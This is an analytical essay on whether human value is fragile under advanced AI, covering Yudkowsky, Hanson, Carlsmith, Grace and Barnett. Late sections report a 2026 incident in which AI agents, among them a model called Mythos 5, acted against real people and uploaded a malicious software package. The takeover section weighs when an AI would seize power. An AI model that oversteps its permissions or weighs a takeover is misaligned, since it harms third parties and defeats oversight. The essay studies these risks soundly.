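In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky replies to an imagined critic who thinks it bigoted to bind the future to human tastes. Yudkowsky grew up on the same science fiction as the critic, in which villains enslaved aliens for looking different, and he still sides with the heroes who knew better. But he points out that wanting many kinds of mind to flourish is itself a human value, which only some humans hold and a paperclip maximizer lacks. Similarly, an inventor may discard an old design rule because he wants a better mousetrap, but if he discarded that aim too, he would have no reason to prefer a mousetrap to a heap of wood shavings.

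Yudkowsky concludes from this that valuable things appear only when someone who values them works to create them. If the last minds with such values disappeared, no one would be left who wanted the values back, so he expects the loss to be permanent.

Flowers are only an apparent counterexample, because although nobody who cared about beauty made them, human taste adapted to them. Yudkowsky had discussed flowers in *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* (2008). They evolved to attract bees, and people came to like them because healthy flowers marked fertile land, where fruit and game were likely. Our values could not adapt in this way to a future that contained no one who held them.

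Although our standard exists only in our heads, other minds might still meet it, so Yudkowsky also needs to show that they would hardly ever do so by accident. In the comments, he compared hoping they would to believing that a randomly chosen lottery ticket will win, since the space of possible outcomes is huge, the target is small and the aim is poor. He used the same comparison to explain why his case took so many posts. Each post rebutted another reason for believing in the ticket, so the case was not a chain of steps that would fail if any one of them did.

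### Hanson's question about luck

Hanson told Yudkowsky that he still disagreed, and asked whether he thought it was terribly unlikely, and therefore terribly lucky, that the universe had produced human-like values, or whether good values were unlikely only in the stage after ours. Either answer looks awkward for Yudkowsky. If good values are a tiny fraction of possible values, it seems astonishingly lucky that unguided evolution produced them. If evolution didn't need luck, perhaps the next unguided change won't need it either.

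Yudkowsky referred him to *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, a dialogue in which one speaker marvels that natural selection, which lets elephants starve when they run out of teeth, produced loving parents, true friends and people who turn the other cheek. The other speaker explains each of these. A mother's children carry her genes, for instance, and hunter-gatherers with loyal allies were more formidable than those without. The first speaker still finds it amazing that we ended up praising love and not hate. The second tells him he is marvelling that "your values coincide with themselves". A man makes the same mistake if he thinks it wonderful luck that he was born in the one country where everyone speaks his language. The speakers agree to call the origin of love a "moral miracle", meaning that it is wonderful by the standards it produced but unsurprising as a matter of cause and effect.

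Later in the thread, Yudkowsky gave some rough probabilities. He thought an evolved alien species had a high chance of having something like pleasure and pain, because natural selection easily produces learning by reward. He rated its chance of having a boredom like ours as medium and a sense of humour as low. For a paperclip maximizer that grew out of self-improving code or the work of foolish programmers, he rated the chance of pleasure and pain as medium, and of boredom and humour as low. A reader thanked him for the ratings but said the supporting arguments were missing.

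The moral miracle answers the first half of Hanson's question well. Evolution had no target, so it didn't need luck to hit one, and creatures with other values would have been just as pleased with their own history. But our successors will also be pleased with their history, whatever they value, and Hanson could take this as a reason not to worry. Yudkowsky can reply that we have to choose with the values we have now, just as the man with the titanium pill does. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't show how likely the next change is to produce something we would like.

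The ratings don't fit the thesis as Yudkowsky worded it. If evolved aliens very probably feel something like pleasure and may well want novelty, a galaxy full of them would contain a fair amount that people value, even though they inherited nothing from us. Yudkowsky came close to saying this in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he wrote that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness independently. The thesis is more plausible if it applies only to minds that neither inherited our values nor evolved as we did. Even then, the ratings are incomplete because they leave out sympathy and don't mention consciousness directly. They also don't cover the AIs Hanson expects, which would develop under long competition and might resemble evolved aliens more than paperclip maximizers.

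### The thesis in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book is mainly about human extinction, and they say the worth of a future without humans isn't important to its core argument. They discuss the subject in the online supplement, under the heading *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* They answer that they do care, including about minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They would like humanity to build superintelligence some day, and call a future locked into the values of 21st-century people "outright dystopian".

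Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people with such wide sympathies have especially good reason to fear a rushed superintelligence. Most possible minds don't care whether other ways of life exist, so the first one to gain overwhelming power would probably use everything within reach for its own ends. The two compare this to the paradox of tolerance, in which a society that tolerates everyone may fall to the intolerant. They would even consider creating a few minds that care nothing for variety or sentience, in the distant future and with safeguards, because these might add something interesting to a diverse civilisation, but they would never give such a mind absolute power.

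Soares illustrates the danger with a parable he wrote in 2023. An engineer who values complexity is relieved to think that an AI's goals will be complex. The AI then kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human shapes dance and speak, and no two ever say the same thing. The shows have no audience, because the AI never had feelings and took itself apart long ago to make room for more of them. The parable adds variety to the earlier example of a mind without experience. This is awkward for Hanson, who said a universe with no complexity would disappoint him, because the puppet shows are highly complex. He could rule them out by insisting on descendants who are passionate and lively, but he would then be relying on some of the human values that Yudkowsky wants to protect.

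The later version avoids the difficulty about evolved aliens, because by a "valuable" future Yudkowsky and Soares mean one with room for "weird and wondrous alien civilizations". They also expect AIs to miss human values by much more than the minds in the 2009 thought experiments, which lacked only one thing. *Resources for Chapter 5* says that AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount, and that its preferences will probably be only loosely related to what its makers trained it for. If that is right, the case for expecting disaster depends less on value being fragile than it used to, since an AI that cares about nothing we care about would be a disaster even if value were robust. Fragility matters most if developers come close to success, or if Hanson is right that AIs will inherit a large part of human culture.

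Yudkowsky's practical advice has also changed. In 2009 he warned against giving up control of the future. He and Soares now recommend that humanity back off from superintelligence until it understands much more. They hope that people can later plant good "seeds" for the future, then step back and let them grow freely and wildly. Hanson objects in his review that the reasoning behind this advice would condemn human descendants too. But he and Yudkowsky both hope that our descendants will eventually be free to become strange. They disagree about what has to happen first, and Yudkowsky and Soares's plan requires somebody to decide when the seeds are ready and to hold everyone else back until then.

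## When a missing value ruins the whole

Yudkowsky's argument begins with the claim that a future can be worthless because the minds in charge lack one part of human value. His thought experiments make this plausible for boredom, real achievement and consciousness, but they do not show when a single loss would do so much damage. That depends on how the parts of value combine, whether a part is missing or only slightly wrong, and how hard the mind in charge pushes towards its goal.

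### An illustration with two values

Suppose that only novelty and satisfaction make a future good, and that a powerful mind has 100 units of resources to divide between them. If the value of the future is the square root of the product of the two amounts, an even split gives √(50 × 50), or 50. If the value is instead the average of the two amounts, it is 50 however the mind divides its units.

| Novelty | Satisfaction | Value by the square-root rule | Value by the average |
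|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 49 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 46 | 50 |
| 10 | 90 | 30 | 50 |
| 5 | 95 | 22 | 50 |
| 1 | 99 | 10 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

A mind that cares only about satisfaction will put all 100 units into it. By the square-root rule this makes the future worthless, but by the average nothing is lost. Anyone who thinks the trillionth replay of a perfect day adds nothing is using something like the square-root rule, because they believe no amount of satisfaction can replace novelty. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay *An even deeper atheism*, mentions friends whose ethics would allow the best experiences to repeat for ever.

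Getting the weights slightly wrong does little harm, even by the square-root rule. A mind that multiplies the two values together as we do, but gives satisfaction 60 per cent of the weight, will split its units 60 to 40, making the future worth about 49 instead of 50. But the mind also needs roughly the right rule for combining the values. If it adds up the units, counting each unit of satisfaction as 0.51 and each unit of novelty as 0.49, it will do best by its own standard if it spends everything on satisfaction and produces no novelty, even though it cares about novelty almost as much as we do.

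The table also shows why it matters how far the mind pursues satisfaction. A mind that cares only about satisfaction but stops at a split of 70 to 30 lowers the value of the future by about 4. Taking the last unit away from novelty lowers it by 10.

A Less Wrong post, *On the fragility of values*, reaches a similar result with a harsher rule. It considers a hundred good things, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and sets the value of the world equal to whichever is lowest. If the programmers forget autonomy, the AI never raises it above zero, so the world is worth zero. If they include all hundred but also add a stray term that ranges from 0 to 1, the AI will never give up more than 1 unit of true value for it, because it can't gain more than 1 from it. The post concludes that values are fragile while people are defining them and fairly robust once the definition is complete.

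One commenter pointed out that under this rule an AI would have to turn down a thousandfold improvement in nearly everything if it made the lowest item very slightly worse. Few people would turn that down, so human values can't all follow this rule. But Yudkowsky's thesis requires only a few values whose complete loss nothing could make up for. Most people would trade some variety for comfort, but many of them wouldn't trade away all consciousness for anything.

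### Why a good measure fails at the extremes

Yudkowsky sometimes goes further and claims that small errors are ruinous too. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what an AI made from it would fall off rapidly. The usual argument for this is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people aim at it.

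In the version called *extremal Goodhart*, a measure tracks what we value in ordinary cases but fails at the extremes. A school might count library loans to find out which pupils read most. This works quite well, because children who borrow more books usually read more. But if the school could search every possible pupil for the one with the most loans, it would find a child who checks the same pamphlet in and out all day without reading it.

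Carlsmith describes how the same thing could happen with an AI. Its goal may be similar enough to ours that the two agree in the situations people have met so far. But a very powerful AI would search a much larger range of possible outcomes, where the two no longer agree. The outcome the AI rates highest is then no better by our standards than one picked at random. Most random arrangements of matter are dull, so the AI's ideal future would probably be dull too.

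Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight, and says its supporters need to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. It can't break down if the measure is never off by more than a certain amount, because the option that scores highest then falls short of the best by at most twice that amount. If a hiker's altimeter is never wrong by more than ten metres, for example, the hill with the highest reading is at most twenty metres lower than the highest hill. The library count fails because it is wildly wrong about a few possible pupils, and a wide enough search finds them. So extremal Goodhart is a danger when a goal goes badly wrong somewhere outside the cases that shaped it. Whether an AI's goals would do so depends on how AIs generalise, which pure reasoning can't settle.

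### What the general thesis requires

Carlsmith later defined value fragility as a relation between any two agents whose values differ slightly, even after each has thought them through. Value is fragile between them if a future that one optimises very intensely would, by default, be worth little to the other. The definition doesn't mention AI, so it could also apply between two humans.

Carlsmith lists several things that would have to be true for this to matter in practice. Advanced agents would have to settle on a fairly consistent set of values and act on it, because an agent with contradictory goals may have no definite goal to pursue to an extreme. They would also have to pursue their values extremely hard. He thinks this is a substantial assumption, since an advanced agent might want only modest amounts of things, or care about keeping certain rules as well as about results. For example,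 an AI that got 99 per cent of what it wanted from a few resources would gain little from the rest of the galaxy.

The thesis also fails for some pairs of values that sound alike. An AI that wants at least one paperclip would be fully satisfied by a paperclip maximizer's future. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering might not mind that future much either, because paperclips don't suffer. If one agent is even a little kind, meaning it wants things to go well by the other's standards, a future it controls may contain a good deal that the other values.

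Carlsmith worries that constantly using paperclips as the example makes fragility look more obvious than it is, because a paperclip maximizer's values differ more than slightly from ours. He suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has somewhat odd ideas of what those words mean. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to pursue its values before its actions became terrible.

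He also separates fragility from the question of whether an AI would seize power. If seizing power is very easy, an AI might do it to gain the last 1 per cent of what it wants, even if it would get the other 99 per cent under human rule. Fragility matters more when the attempt is risky, because the AI's choice then depends more on how it regards a future run by humans.

Suppose an AI rates a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, and has no other scruples. If it rates a human future at 99, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent. If our values are as worthless to it as paperclips are to us, it might rate a human future at 1, and any chance above 1 per cent would be enough. Carlsmith therefore suggests that people make credible promises to share power with AIs, which would raise the AI's rating of a human future. This would work only if the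 AI believed the promises and wanted something people can reasonably give.

### How fragile, exactly?

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Grace doubts that an AI whose values are slightly off would destroy everything of value. She notes that in the standard examples, someone writes out a description of human values and leaves one out entirely. She thinks modern AI systems would make a different sort of mistake because they learn from data. A person describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a system that has learned from thousands of photographs produces imperfect faces that nearly always have them.

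Grace's comparison answers the worry about omissions well, but it doesn't answer extremal Goodhart. A program that generates faces is normally meant to produce a typical face. When researchers instead search for the image that most strongly triggers part of an image-recognition network, they often get noise and strange patterns that no person would recognise. A commenter under Grace's post expected any maximizer to exploit flaws in its model of human morality in the same way. People who want a picture of a face have no reason to search this way, and Grace's comparison will fit future AIs well if they mostly imitate good examples of human conduct. It is less reassuring about AIs that learn by trial and reward, because their training favours whatever scores highest.

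Grace also doubts the examples' assumption that one AI takes over suddenly and keeps its first set of values for ever. If AI becomes a large part of the world gradually, people can go on changing it, and the outcome depends on whether they correct its errors faster than its influence grows. She points out that the world is already full of things whose aims differ from most people's, including companies, political contests and some very odd individuals, and that laws and social pressure keep them roughly in line. She already finds this somewhat alarming, and isn't sure that imperfect AI would make it worse. Even if the AI's values eventually became permanent, she thinks the world might still be wonderful, though not the best possible.

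Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed the discussion that followed and thought most people in it were arguing about different claims. In his view, fragility is how much worse the future gets if you change the aims of those who shape it by a certain amount. That depends on the change and on how the rest of the world works. Someone who imagines a single all-powerful maximizer will say that value is fragile, while someone who imagines many limited systems, whose makers keep adjusting them, will say it isn't, and both may be right about the case they have in mind.

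Turner also defends Yudkowsky's original claim, which doesn't depend on any particular design of AI. A good future needs resources, and nearly every other purpose would use the same resources differently. So something, whether humanity, an AI or many institutions, has to keep steering them towards what people value. This is a good reason to expect an unguided future to be much worse than a guided one. The claim that an unguided future would contain almost nothing of value needs more support, because purposes that aren't ours might still produce some of what we want along the way.

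Another participant thought people need to know what counts as a slight error before asking whether one is fatal. Two goals may seem almost identical to a person but differ greatly in the concepts an AI uses, or the reverse. If a tourist asks for "something light" for lunch and gets a feather, the request has been met almost literally, but the tourist still has nothing to eat. Grace's hope that learned values would be close to ours therefore depends on their being close in the ways that matter to people, which nobody can yet check reliably.

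### Whether boredom would return on its own

Several readers of Yudkowsky's posts thought he had too quickly concluded that lost values would stay lost. They argued that any mind that has to search needs to avoid repeating searches it has already made, and that this is more or less what boredom is. A mind without boredom as a terminal value would therefore acquire it as an instrumental one. Yudkowsky answers in *Value is Fragile* that most minds would explore only as much as was efficient, then repeat the best thing they had found. One reader replied that minds would settle into repetition only when little was left to discover. A civilisation spreading across a galaxy would keep meeting new surroundings and problems, so it might never reach that point.

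Another reader looked to animals for evidence, observing that spiders, sea urchins and most fish seem to put up with extreme monotony, while parrots, dogs and people suffer from it. The first group mostly have small brains, short lives, many offspring and a narrow habitat, so their species can adapt by natural selection without individuals learning much. The second group live longer and have to cope with change. He concluded that if intelligent minds go on competing, they will keep changing one another's surroundings and will have to keep learning, so boredom will survive. His evidence is fairly thin, because all these animals are related and he admitted judging most of the first group by how little they moved.

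These readers are probably right that some exploration would continue, and even a little might add a lot of value. Under the square-root rule in the illustration, an AI that produced 5 units of novelty just because they were useful would raise the value of the future from 0 to 22, nearly half the maximum. But novelty that is useful to an AI may not be the kind that people care about. Two armies in an endless arms race would keep inventing new weapons while every soldier lived the same day over and over. The objection succeeds only if the need to learn would enrich the lives of beings who can enjoy it, rather than just keep a few machines doing research.

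The same dispute arose over autonomy in the comments on *On the fragility of values*. One reader argued that people want autonomy only because it helps them get other things, so an AI's designers could safely leave it out. Another answered that he was a libertarian and valued it for its own sake. If a value is only instrumental, leaving it out does no harm, since a capable mind will rediscover it whenever it is useful. But designers who can't tell which values are instrumental would take a large risk by leaving any out.

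### Many minds instead of one

In Yudkowsky's thought experiments, a single mind controls everything. Hanson expects many competing minds, so the fragility thesis could be true of a single mind and still not apply to the future he describes. Carlsmith thinks many people share the feeling that value is safer when power is spread out, but he hasn't found a convincing argument for it. In the difficult case he considers, many agents share the future and none of them has your exact values. They might bargain until they act like a single agent with a mixture of their goals, or they might divide up the universe and fill it with paperclips, staples and drawing pins instead of just paperclips.

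The illustration suggests one way that having many AIs could help. Suppose that each AI has a one in ten chance of caring about novelty. An AI that does splits its resources evenly between novelty and satisfaction, while one that doesn't spends everything on satisfaction. If one AI controls all 100 units, there is a 90 per cent chance that the future contains no novelty and is worth nothing. If ten AIs control ten units each, and their values are independent, the chance that none of them cares about novelty falls to about 35 per cent. If exactly one does, the future contains 5 units of novelty and is worth 22.

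This calculation depends on two assumptions that may be false. If companies train all ten AIs in similar ways on similar text, what one lacks the others will probably lack too. The calculation also treats novelty in one place as making up for monotony everywhere else, and someone who lived among the nine monotonous AIs might disagree.

Competition can also remove initial values, as in Hanson's forecast for ems. An AI that devotes half its resources to novelty will lose ground to its rivals unless the novelty helps it grow. So spreading power among many minds protects a value best if the value is useful to those who hold it, or if something limits how far the others can expand. One commenter on Carlsmith's discussion suggested that such a limit could arise if agents came to want one another to keep control of their own shares, which would make value much less fragile between them. But this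 respect is itself a value, and the commenter wasn't sure whether most agents would still hold it after long reflection.

### What language models have shown

In 2009 no computer program could sensibly answer whether it would be good to relive one happy day for ever. Language models can now discuss this question at length. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should lead Yudkowsky and his colleagues to conclude that alignment is easier than they had thought.

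Barnett distinguishes between an AI understanding human values, people being able to specify those values, and an AI caring about them. An AI that understood our values could still lie about them or keep quiet. To specify them, people need something they can consult that reliably tells them how good an outcome is. Yudkowsky once illustrated the difficulty with a wish to get one's mother out of a building. A genie that grants the wish literally might throw her out, because the wisher forgot to add that she should be unharmed. Barnett observes that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, usually does what people mean and can tell them openly which outcomes are good or bad, about as well as an average person. He therefore thinks it was well on the way to solving the specification problem, at least by human standards.

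Yudkowsky's side replied that the hard part was always making an AI care about human values. In a passage Barnett quotes, Soares recalls people arguing that an AI could of course learn about those values by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans. Barnett agrees that Yudkowsky's side never expected AIs to lack this understanding, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares. But he cites earlier talks and papers in which they also described specifying human values as a serious difficulty, and his evidence on this point is good.

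Barnett's argument best answers the fear of omissions. A model trained on the writing of millions of people is unlikely to omit boredom or consciousness, as a programmer writing a list might. The argument is less useful against extremal Goodhart. Barnett suggests that people could in principle connect such a model's judgements to a powerful maximizer and get a benevolent AI. But judgements that are accurate for familiar outcomes may be wrong for very strange ones, and the maximizer would search for whatever outcome the model rated highest. Some commenters on the post also noticed that Barnett used "human values" to mean roughly what people say when asked, while his opponents meant what people would conclude after a great deal of ideal reflection.

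In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett concedes that GPT-4 might be lying about its motives, or might predict human morality without caring about it. He thinks it is simpler to suppose that its good behaviour carries over to new situations, as a decent person's would, but he adds that this doesn't prove smarter AIs will be easy to align.

An incident in 2026 counts against this simpler explanation, at least for one model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. On 28 July, its staff noticed unusual data leaving their research systems during a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters, so the conditions were much looser than is usual in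 public use.

In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

Anthropic has described an incident in which its model Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it thought it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic sees part of the problem as recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

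Mythos 5 had clear evidence that it was on the real internet and went ahead anyway. This gives limited support to the reply that understanding is not the same as caring, because a model that really believed it was in a simulation may not have thought it was harming anyone. The incident is even weaker evidence that AIs have strange terminal values. A salesman who misleads customers to meet a target may know that it is wrong, and nobody concludes that he has an alien mind. But the illustration with novelty and satisfaction applies to both him and the model, because a value that a mind can describe but doesn't act on adds no more to the future than one it never had.

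In an earlier test, reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed case of any of four leading models sabotaging research on AI safety.

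## Whether the fear of AI values applies equally to human descendants

Hanson's *parity argument* is that whatever makes changed AI values alarming applies equally to changed human values. He thinks we have about as much reason to worry about the people of the year 3000 as about AIs, though nobody can test those people for bad behaviour as AISI can test AIs.

Hanson has made this argument in several forms. In 2012 he replied to a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers at the institute Yudkowsky founded, who had written as though AI raised an entirely new problem. Hanson said their concerns depended little on how artificial our descendants would be. A reader later posted his reply to Less Wrong as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*. Hanson gave the sharpest version in his September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where he tried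 to reduce Yudkowsky and Soares's case to absurdity.

### The argument in steps

Hanson begins by paraphrasing the book's core argument. Natural selection shaped human appetites, but it would have been very hard to predict from this that people would like ice cream or sex with contraception, or that peacocks would like giant colourful tails. Similarly, an AI's makers can learn little from training it about what it will want once it is far more powerful, and most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. Joyful or valuable minds are also rare, so training is unlikely to produce one. At least two readers have since mistaken this paraphrase for the book's own text.

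Hanson objects that the reasoning has nothing to do with machines in particular. Set out in full, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. If selection or training shaped a mind, we can't tell from this what it will want in new circumstances.
2. A mind that might want almost anything, and is much more powerful than its neighbours, will probably kill them.
3. Minds that are happy, or embody anything of value, are rare, so selection and training are unlikely to produce them.
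4. Selection and training will change our human descendants as well as AIs.
5. So our changed human descendants will be joyless and worthless, and will kill anyone weaker than they are.
6. This is absurd, so at least one of the first three steps is wrong.

He adds that the reasoning applies to any division of future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them". Left-handers, for example, make up about a tenth of humanity. Both they and right-handers will change over the next thousand years, and nobody can predict what right-handers will want by then. If that ignorance were enough to predict a massacre, left-handers should start planning against right-handers now. But according to the third step, neither group will be happy later, so Hanson asks why anyone should care who wins.

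Left-handers can safely ignore this advice because they share families, laws and nearly all of their nature with right-handers. Whatever changes one group will probably change the other in similar ways, so we can predict that they will get along even if we don't know what either will want. Anyone who fears AIs more than human descendants therefore has to name something that human descendants will keep and AIs will lack.

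### The three claims Hanson doubts

Hanson picks out three strong claims that he thinks a reader can reasonably doubt:

- that joy and happiness are very rare among minds
- that past selection or training tells us nothing at all about what a mind will want
- that people can influence AIs only at the start and lose all influence afterwards

He suspects that joy is common. He also thinks people might spend a long period watching how AIs behave and rewarding the behaviour they like.

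Mowshowitz answered all three doubts the same week, in *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies* (2025). He grants that joy may be common, but says he can easily imagine worlds that contain happy minds and are still worth nothing to him. He agrees with the book about influence, expecting people's say over the future to shrink rapidly once AI is sufficiently superhuman, and he sees no reason to think their rewards would still matter much. He also says Yudkowsky and Soares never claimed that training tells us nothing, and that Hanson attributes a much stronger claim to them than the one they made.

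The passages Hanson quotes from the book mostly support Mowshowitz on this. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the link between an AI's training and its eventual wants would be complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance and "possibly not predictable in principle". That is a weaker claim than saying training gives no information about those wants. But they also write that a mature AI's preferences are vanishingly unlikely to match ours "no matter how it was trained", so Hanson's version exaggerates their view but has some basis in it. Elsewhere they limit their forecast to methods that remotely resemble current ones, and say a machine could feel joy if people carefully crafted it to. They object to a careless way of making minds, and the fourth step of Hanson's argument leaves this out.

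After a reader copied Hanson's review to the EA Forum in January 2026, two commenters disagreed about how well anyone could predict the results of natural selection or AI training. Falk Lieder thought the taste for ice cream was predictable, because creatures with limited brainpower recognise rich food and other useful things by only a few features, and so are drawn to new things that share them. He thought that if developers could predict similar failures in AIs, they might prevent them or keep AIs away from the situations that cause them. Erich Grunewald replied that this works for ice cream and sucralose but probably not for peacocks' tails, and that nobody could have derived poetry, chess, comedy or monasteries from natural selection. He thought Lieder's approach might let us predict that an AI's training will misfire, but not how.

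Grunewald meant his list to support Yudkowsky and Soares, but most people are glad to have poetry and comedy. A desire can be unpredictable without being worthless, which is part of Hanson's argument. Yudkowsky can answer that we approve of poetry because we are the creatures who ended up liking it.

In the same thread, the reader who had copied the review quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs to dogs. Most dogs are friendly because breeders control which ones reproduce and select strongly against aggression. AI companies also decide which systems to develop and release, and they want friendly ones. If this comparison is sound, AIs are for now easier to predict than our great-grandchildren, whom nobody breeds for friendliness. The comparison stops being reassuring once AIs design other AIs without much supervision, as Hanson expects them eventually to do, because they would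 then be more like feral dogs.

No signed reply from Yudkowsky or Soares to the review has turned up, though either may have answered it on social media or in a comment thread. One commenter under the review answers Hanson with an analogy about car engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't make a working engine, but engineers who know what they are doing can still change an engine's design and keep it running, while random changes will break it.

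This is a good answer to the charge that the book condemns all change. But Hanson reads history as showing that nobody has ever engineered human values. If he is right, human culture has been changing the blueprint more or less at random for thousands of years, and the engine still runs. Either the engine is sturdier than the commenter thinks, or something has been limiting the changes.

### A stable human nature

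Human nature is the obvious candidate for a relevant difference between human descendants and AIs, and Garfinkel also relied on it when he disagreed with Hanson. However far a culture drifts, its members have to teach its values to babies born much like those of foragers, while developers can change an AI's whole design from one version to the next.

Hanson thinks people rely on this difference without being able to defend it. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he reported that most people who responded to him worried far more about unaligned AIs than about unaligned humans. They presumed that humans must still share far more of what we value, but couldn't explain much about why. In another conversation that Lantz paraphrased, Hanson told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that the pessimists must believe both that AIs would go beyond all reasonable bounds and that our other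 descendants would not, whatever technology they used and whatever cultures they grew into.

Hanson also complains that people compare the strangest AIs of the far future with the humans of today. He thinks it would be fairer to compare near-term AIs, which he expects to be a lot like us, with near-term humans, and far-future AIs with far-future humans. Laughter, love, law and markets exist because they do something useful, so he expects some version of them to persist among both AIs and humans. He finds that this often doesn't satisfy people, who want their descendants to laugh and love in the human way.

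Readers of the *2012 Robin Hanson comment* on Less Wrong thought calling AIs descendants begged the question. One argued that you could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child, but that would be no reason to treat it like one, and that Hanson would have to show that AIs resemble descendants in the ways that matter. Another thought disagreements between human generations, over which god to worship or which enemies to kill, were trivial compared with one over whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware.

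The first reader also thought Hanson's argument worked better for ems than for AIs built from scratch, because an AI's builders have to give it human values and may fail. An em and an AI could differ greatly on their first day even if they were equally strange after a thousand years.

Human nature is therefore a real difference between human descendants and AIs, and the return of forager attitudes in rich countries is some evidence that it still limits how far values can move. But it limits only descendants who keep roughly our genes and brains. Ems could alter their brains directly, and genetic engineering could loosen this limit more slowly.

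### Speed

Some people have told Hanson that they accept his summary of the book but think AIs might change faster than other descendants. He replies that culture should change people's values fairly fast too. He also doesn't see why he should care about clock time rather than how much the creatures involved experience during the change.

Aaronson does care how fast the change happens. In Lantz's account, he thinks people would accept each generation changing by 1 per cent, even if their distant descendants were eventually very different. He thinks an abrupt takeover would alarm people much more, partly because they would have less chance to influence whatever replaced them.

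Suppose each generation keeps 99 per cent of the previous generation's values. After 69 generations, about half of the original values remain. At 25 years per generation, this takes about 1,700 years, and someone who lives through three generations sees a 3 per cent change. If AI companies released a new model every six months, and each model kept 99 per cent of the previous one's values, the same loss would take less than 35 years. The change per generation is equally small in both cases, but a woman who was 30 when the AI models began to change would be 64 when half of what she cared about was gone. The courts, schools and elections that might have corrected this would have run at their usual pace.

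Hanson thinks that even without AI, people alive today might overlap with descendants who don't share their values, are more powerful than they are and come into conflict with them. In his 2023 post, he assumed that cultures change at rates that roughly track technology and the economy, and that these rates will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, a person who lived for eighty years would see as much cultural change as now takes 4,000 years.

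This forecast is hard to reconcile with his view that growth is slow mainly because factories can't make workers. Without AIs or ems, factories still couldn't make them, and it isn't clear what else would make everything change fifty times faster. In Lantz's retelling, Hanson tells Mowshowitz that the economy could double every year and "we" would still be adapting. When Mowshowitz asks who "we" are, Hanson says he means whoever dominates the economy. That group might not include biological humans.

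### Continuity between generations

Aaronson gives a different reason why people accept some changes and fear others. He has little in common with his two-year-old self, who knew nothing of quantum computing, but he identifies with that child because he can trace a line back through himself at thirty and at twenty. People may accept strange descendants if they can trace a similar line to them, and an AI that rapidly rewrites itself seems to break that line.

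Hanson replies that AI will also change continuously, since each new version won't be very different from the last. He thinks people who see a break are really thinking of a boundary around the space of human minds, which AIs cross but grandchildren don't.

Aaronson also imagines Plato arriving in the present, disoriented at first but at home after a decade or so. Hanson says many people would say Plato adapts because he is human, and would expect minds drawn from a larger space of possible minds to drift at random and never converge with ours. He suggests that starting in the right place may also matter, since AIs will begin alongside us, after thousands of years of human history have narrowed the possible paths.

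Hanson has the stronger argument here, because continuity is too easy to achieve. Dog breeders got from wolves to pugs without any puppy looking very different from its mother. A long enough series of small changes could lead from us to a paperclip maximizer, and the result would be no more worth having because each step was small. Gradual change does let people who still hold most of the old values object at every stage. But this helps only if they have the power to affect the outcome, and most generations have had little power over the next.

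### Catastrophe and drift

Lantz suggests a reply that none of Hanson's guests had quite made, which is that the pessimists could say they fear catastrophes more than drift. There may be some values that a civilisation can never move away from once it adopts them, and people can try to avoid those without having an opinion about where values should eventually end up. Lantz notes that Hanson himself fears a trap of this kind, a world government that never lets anybody leave the solar system.

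Hanson had conceded some of this in 2023, when he listed three differences between a foom and what he called the default unaligned future. First, people in a foom make their descendants from metal and mathematics instead of by sex and parenting, which he doubted could matter much. Second, the change is much faster, which he found implausible. Third, a single all-conquering AI is less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property of obsolete humans. In the default future, older minds might hope to retire and live off their investments, though he warned that this was far from assured if a decade brought as much change as a thousand years do now. A commenter thought he had left out an important difference, that all humans die in a foom.

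Hanson can't rule out the catastrophe just by arguing that a foom is unlikely. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz points out that the book's argument doesn't require a foom or a single AI, and that the AI in its main story doesn't foom. He thinks several equally powerful AIs would by default be more dangerous than one, because competition leaves less margin for error and fewer resources for safety.

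Yudkowsky and Soares fear both that AIs will kill everyone and that the future will be worthless, and the speed of change affects these fears differently. Suppose each generation's worth of change carries a 1 per cent risk of falling into a trap that nobody can escape. Over a hundred generations' worth of change, the chance of falling into one is about 63 per cent, whether the change takes 2,500 years or fifty. Someone who cares only about the far future should find the two cases about equally bad, except that slow change leaves more time to spot the traps. Someone who also cares about her own children has much more to fear from fast change.

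History also supports her view. A reader of Hanson's 2012 comment observed that humans often hold different values from their ancestors but seldom have both the ability and the wish to exterminate them. Hanson accepts that anyone who thinks AIs are much less aligned than human descendants must believe something like this, and asks how sure they are that it would last if culture changed much faster. That is a fair question, but most children have depended on their parents and grown up loving them, and undoing this would take a great deal of cultural change.

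### More control instead of less worry

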